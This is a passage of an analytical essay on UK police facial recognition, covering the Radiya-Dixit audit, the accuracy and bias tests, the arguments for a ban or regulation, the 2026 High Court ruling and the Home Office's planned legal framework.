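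The differences became clear at lower thresholds, so the Minderoo Centre argued that the Met's trials, run at 0.55, would have worked less well for Black people than for white people. This is a reasonable inference, though not a measurement. The supplier usually released an improved algorithm each year, according to an executive's evidence to the court in *Bridges*, so the laboratory probably did not test the software the Met used in 2016.

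The study shows that both sides were partly right. The Met can now choose a setting at which an independent laboratory found no significant bias, and the centre welcomed the "substantial improvement" in accuracy. But Radiya-Dixit was also right to want published tests. If the Met had published a test like this before its first deployment, outsiders could have pressed it to use a higher threshold from the start.

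The good results do not extend to every police system. The same laboratory later tested the retrospective search tool on the Police National Database, which holds custody pictures from forces across the country. Results released in December 2025 showed that, at a low threshold, the tool produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Radiya-Dixit had not audited this kind of search, but her scorecard's questions about fairness to different groups apply to it.

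Sampson warned at the launch that "designing out bias from an algorithm" would not prevent biased use. Detecting biased use would require the records of stops and arrests that Radiya-Dixit could not find for the Met's trial. Laboratory tests with volunteers and photographs cannot replace those records.

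## Do the findings justify a ban in public spaces?

In October 2022 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy used the audit's results to back campaigners who wanted to ban police facial recognition in places open to the public. It said that the law did not protect people well enough from the technology's harms and that the deployments had failed to meet minimum standards.

Many others agreed with the first reason. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee called for a moratorium on live facial recognition in July 2019, according to Computer Weekly. The same article says others have called for regulation, including a House of Lords committee, the equality regulator, two former biometrics commissioners and the barrister Matthew Ryder, who led an independent legal review. For years the Home Office answered that a "comprehensive" framework already existed. But someone who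 thinks the law is inadequate may want better rules instead of a ban.

### From three failed trials to a general ban

Three trials are a narrow basis for a rule that would cover every force. Radiya-Dixit audited two of the 43 territorial police forces in England and Wales, and both were still experimenting. But some of the failures suggest a wider problem. For example, no law required a force to have an independent ethics committee with the power to stop a deployment, so a third force could have started using the technology without one.

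The case for a ban also depends on what the police would lose. In the trials this was very little, since the Met's ten deployments led to eight arrests. Arrest figures for later years are much higher.

The findings support suspending the technology more strongly than banning it permanently. A force that cannot show that its system is lawful and fair should not scan crowds while it gathers the evidence. This argument puts the burden of proof on the police, but it does not assume that no force will ever meet it.

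The scope of the proposed ban is also unclear. It would clearly cover a camera van in a shopping street, and probably an officer using a phone app there. It might not cover a retrospective search of CCTV footage from the same street. Sampson said at the launch, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's transcript, that public-space surveillance was no longer about where police put a camera but about what they do with the images on everybody's cameras. A ban defined by place could let police identify people a day later from someone else's recording. If the ban is meant to cover such searches, the three trials provide no direct evidence about them.

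### Would the ban end once the law improved?

Both of the centre's reasons could stop applying, because Parliament could pass a better law and police forces could meet the standards. The reasoning therefore fits a moratorium, although the centre called for a ban and set no conditions for lifting it.

Some of Radiya-Dixit's other remarks suggest a more lasting objection. She said at the launch that the harms "move well beyond the issues of bias" in the algorithm, and that people had to consider "the broader structures in our society". She added that transparency is not accountability, since a force can publish everything about a harmful deployment and still face no consequences. Haider pointed to accusations of racism and misogyny within the police, which a more accurate algorithm would not address.

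These are good reasons to doubt that passing a bias test makes a deployment acceptable. They do not show that legislation could never be enough, because a law can also restrict watchlists, require records of stops and give people a way to complain. Anyone who wanted the ban to continue under a strong law would need a further argument, such as that scanning people without suspicion is wrong however well the police do it. Haider came close to making this argument when she compared indiscriminate surveillance to being constantly stopped and searched. The comparison is apt in that neither requires suspicion, but a search takes time and can be humiliating, while most people the software scans never have to stop.

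### Could people protect themselves instead?

Radiya-Dixit had already studied a technical alternative to legislation. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2022), she, Sanghyun Hong, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr examined tools that slightly alter photographs before people post them online. If a company collects the altered photographs and trains its software on them, the software should learn the wrong features and fail to recognise the person in an unaltered picture.

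The researchers found that the company has the advantage because a person cannot improve the disguise on a photograph once the company has collected it. The company can train its software to cope with a particular tool, or keep the photographs until a better model defeats the disguise without any special effort. A tool that protects photographs today may therefore fail to protect the same ones next year. The researchers concluded that people needed legislation to restrict the technology.

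People have even fewer options against police watchlists, because officers take the custody photographs and nobody can alter them before they enter the database. The paper supports legal protection over technical self-defence, but it does not help decide between a ban and strict regulation.

### Narrower uses and regulated uses

Haider's proposal to allow only non-live, one-to-one comparisons is in some ways stricter than the audit's proposed ban, because it would apply everywhere and rule out watchlists altogether. Police could check whether a person in custody matched a particular record, but they could not search a database for an unknown suspect caught on CCTV. This would remove the risk of a false match from a large database, but police would lose one of the technology's main uses in investigations.

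Sampson wanted police to use the technology under firm conditions, with suppliers they could trust. He said companies had told him their "black box" technology was too complicated for even them to explain. He thought this unacceptable when the police have to satisfy the equality duty, and said companies that cannot meet a minimum standard of transparency should not bid for public money. Haider doubted that such partnerships would work. She said companies protect their profits by keeping secrets, and public bodies cite those trade secrets when they refuse freedom of information requests. Sampson's approach therefore requires contracts or laws that force suppliers to disclose what an auditor needs.

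Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University of London, argues that bans prevent the learning needed to make good rules. In a 2023 article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, he proposed regulating live facial recognition incrementally, adjusting the rules as evidence about its risks emerges. In *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026), he recommended that Parliament set the general rules, main safeguards and oversight in an Act and leave the details to secondary legislation, so that the rules could keep up with the technology.

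Radiya-Dixit could reply that a ban in public spaces would still allow a great deal of research, since laboratory tests of the software and experiments on officers' judgement don't require police to scan a crowd. Radiya-Dixit could also point out that police learned less from the early trials than they should have, because the Met left so much unrecorded or unpublished.

Gikay still has a point that some evidence can only come from real use. Laboratory tests cannot show whether cameras discourage people from attending a protest, or whether officers under pressure overrule the software. A sensible compromise would allow limited trials on condition that the force publishes its plans beforehand and its full results afterwards, including stops that led to no further action. None of the three trials in the audit met that condition.

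### Newham's vote

In January 2023, less than three months after the audit, councillors in the London borough of Newham voted unanimously for a suspension of live facial recognition there. They wanted it to last until the country had biometric regulations and safeguards against discrimination. The Met had trialled the technology in Stratford, which is in the borough.

The Met defended the technology as a way to find people wanted for serious offences. A council cannot direct police operations, so the motion could not bind the force. But it showed that elected representatives of an affected community objected, which is the kind of evidence that would help answer the audit's questions on public oversight. The timing alone does not show that the audit influenced the vote.

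### The High Court's 2026 ruling

A stronger challenge came from Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. In February 2024, the Met's system near London Bridge matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned him, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he declined to give fingerprints.

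In August 2025 the regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, said the Met's policy was incompatible with human rights law. It also intervened in the case. The argument, similar to the one that had succeeded in *Bridges*, was that the policy left officers too much discretion over where, why and against whom they used the technology.

On 21 April 2026 two judges, Holgate and Farbey, dismissed the claim. The High Court's press summary explains that they considered only the Met's policy of September 2024, which the force adopted after officers stopped Thompson. Under that policy, the Met may use live facial recognition in three situations:

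- at crime hotspots and missing-person hotspots
- to protect major events and critical national infrastructure
- where specific intelligence indicates that a person the police are looking for is likely to be at a particular location

The judges thought these limits, together with detailed rules on watchlists and authorisation by senior officers, were materially different from the rules in *Bridges*. The claimants objected that the Met could choose hotspots based partly on "operational experience". The judges replied that this meant the force's collective, evidence-based experience, not one officer's hunch. They also noted that the Met must assess whether every deployment is proportionate, including any chilling effect on protest.

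The ruling weakens Radiya-Dixit's first reason for a ban, because it shows that a force can satisfy the "in accordance with the law" test without a dedicated Act of Parliament. It has less bearing on the rest of the argument, because the claimants did not challenge the policy's proportionality or bring a claim under the equality duty, and the judges said they were not concerned with the merits of the technology. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also observed that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. The judges examined one force's policy, so a force with vaguer rules could still lose a similar case.

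The claimants planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Nine days after the judgment, Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026) asked supporters to help pay for the appeal.

### More cameras and more arrests

The Met later used the technology far more than it had during the audited trial. Its live deployments led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025, according to the Home Office's *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition* (2025).

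From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met also tried static cameras in Croydon, south London, temporarily mounted on structures such as lampposts. More than 470,000 people passed them and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). This is about one arrest for every 2,700 people. The force then announced that it would bring static cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of 2026. In Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026), critics accused the police of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

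The people arrested in Croydon included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap, so a ban would now have a real drawback. The arrest figures overstate that drawback, because police would have found some of these people by other means. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also reports that overall crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused.

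Police also used the technology at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture where the Met had held some of its early trials. They stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaching court orders or registration rules. Police may have good reason to monitor sex offenders at a crowded event. But the watchlist included people who were not wanted for a crime, so whether it was proportionate depends on more than the number of arrests.

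In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial of facial recognition on 100 officers' mobile devices (Privacy International, 2026). The audit's criticisms of the South Wales app raise the same questions about this trial: whether its watchlist includes unconvicted people, and how serious an offence must be to put someone on it.

### How far would the government's plans meet the audit's concerns?

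On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced a specific law on police facial recognition, a code of practice that all forces must follow, and an independent watchdog. It now described the existing rules as a "patchwork" that needed a clear, consistent set of laws, much as critics had for years. This does not show that the audit influenced the plans, since others had called for legislation before 2022.

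The plans followed a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026. The Home Office received 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which it did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026). It also considered a survey of 3,920 adults and held discussions with under-represented groups, according to its *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). This is much more consultation than Radiya-Dixit found before the South Wales trial, though it came after years of deployments. The campaign group Liberty welcomed the commitment to a legal framework but said the safeguards should have been in place before the cameras were used.

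On privacy, the first of the audit's four areas of failure, the law would require police use to be proportionate and "intelligence led". Police could use the technology only when they believe that wanted people "could be present in an area". Read literally, this is a weak limit, since that is true of almost any busy part of London. The Met's own policy already sets a higher standard for deployments based on specific intelligence, because the intelligence must indicate that the person is likely to be there. The wording of the Bill may be stricter than the announcement. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality.

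The plans do most to address discrimination by the software. They would require rigorous, independent testing of police technologies for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office also said it had tested a new algorithm for retrospective searches and found it highly accurate and free of bias, and that forces could start using it in 2027. But the announcement includes no requirement to publish test results or record the ethnicity of people officers stop, so the gaps Radiya-Dixit found in the Met's trial could recur.

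The announcement gives less attention to accountability and includes no new route for individual complaints. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using the technology. That would give forces a reason to comply, but it would not give someone in Thompson's position an apology, compensation or even an explanation. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, supported the plans on the basis that a police officer would make the final decision. Thompson's experience shows that this is not enough, since officers were present and still threatened to arrest him.

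The new watchdog is the most direct response to the audit's concerns about oversight. It would take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies, monitor compliance and enforce standards. This could give it some of the power to intervene that Sampson wanted for ethics committees, but it might be slow to stop a deployment because it would have to go to court. Webster welcomed the promise of compliance powers but asked whether the body would have enough money and expertise. He also asked which safeguards Parliament would put in the Act and which it would leave to the code of practice. The same question applies to Gikay's layered system, because a government can usually weaken a code more easily than an Act.

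On 17 November, Webster was still waiting for the government to introduce the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the new framework. Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened a wider investigation into police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026). The MPs asked what governance would keep the technology's use proportionate and maintain public confidence. Evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

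The government has therefore accepted much of Radiya-Dixit's first reason for a ban while rejecting the ban itself. It is also paying £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans available to forces in England and Wales. Until the new law takes effect, Radiya-Dixit can still argue that police should not expand their use of the technology under rules the government itself considers inadequate.
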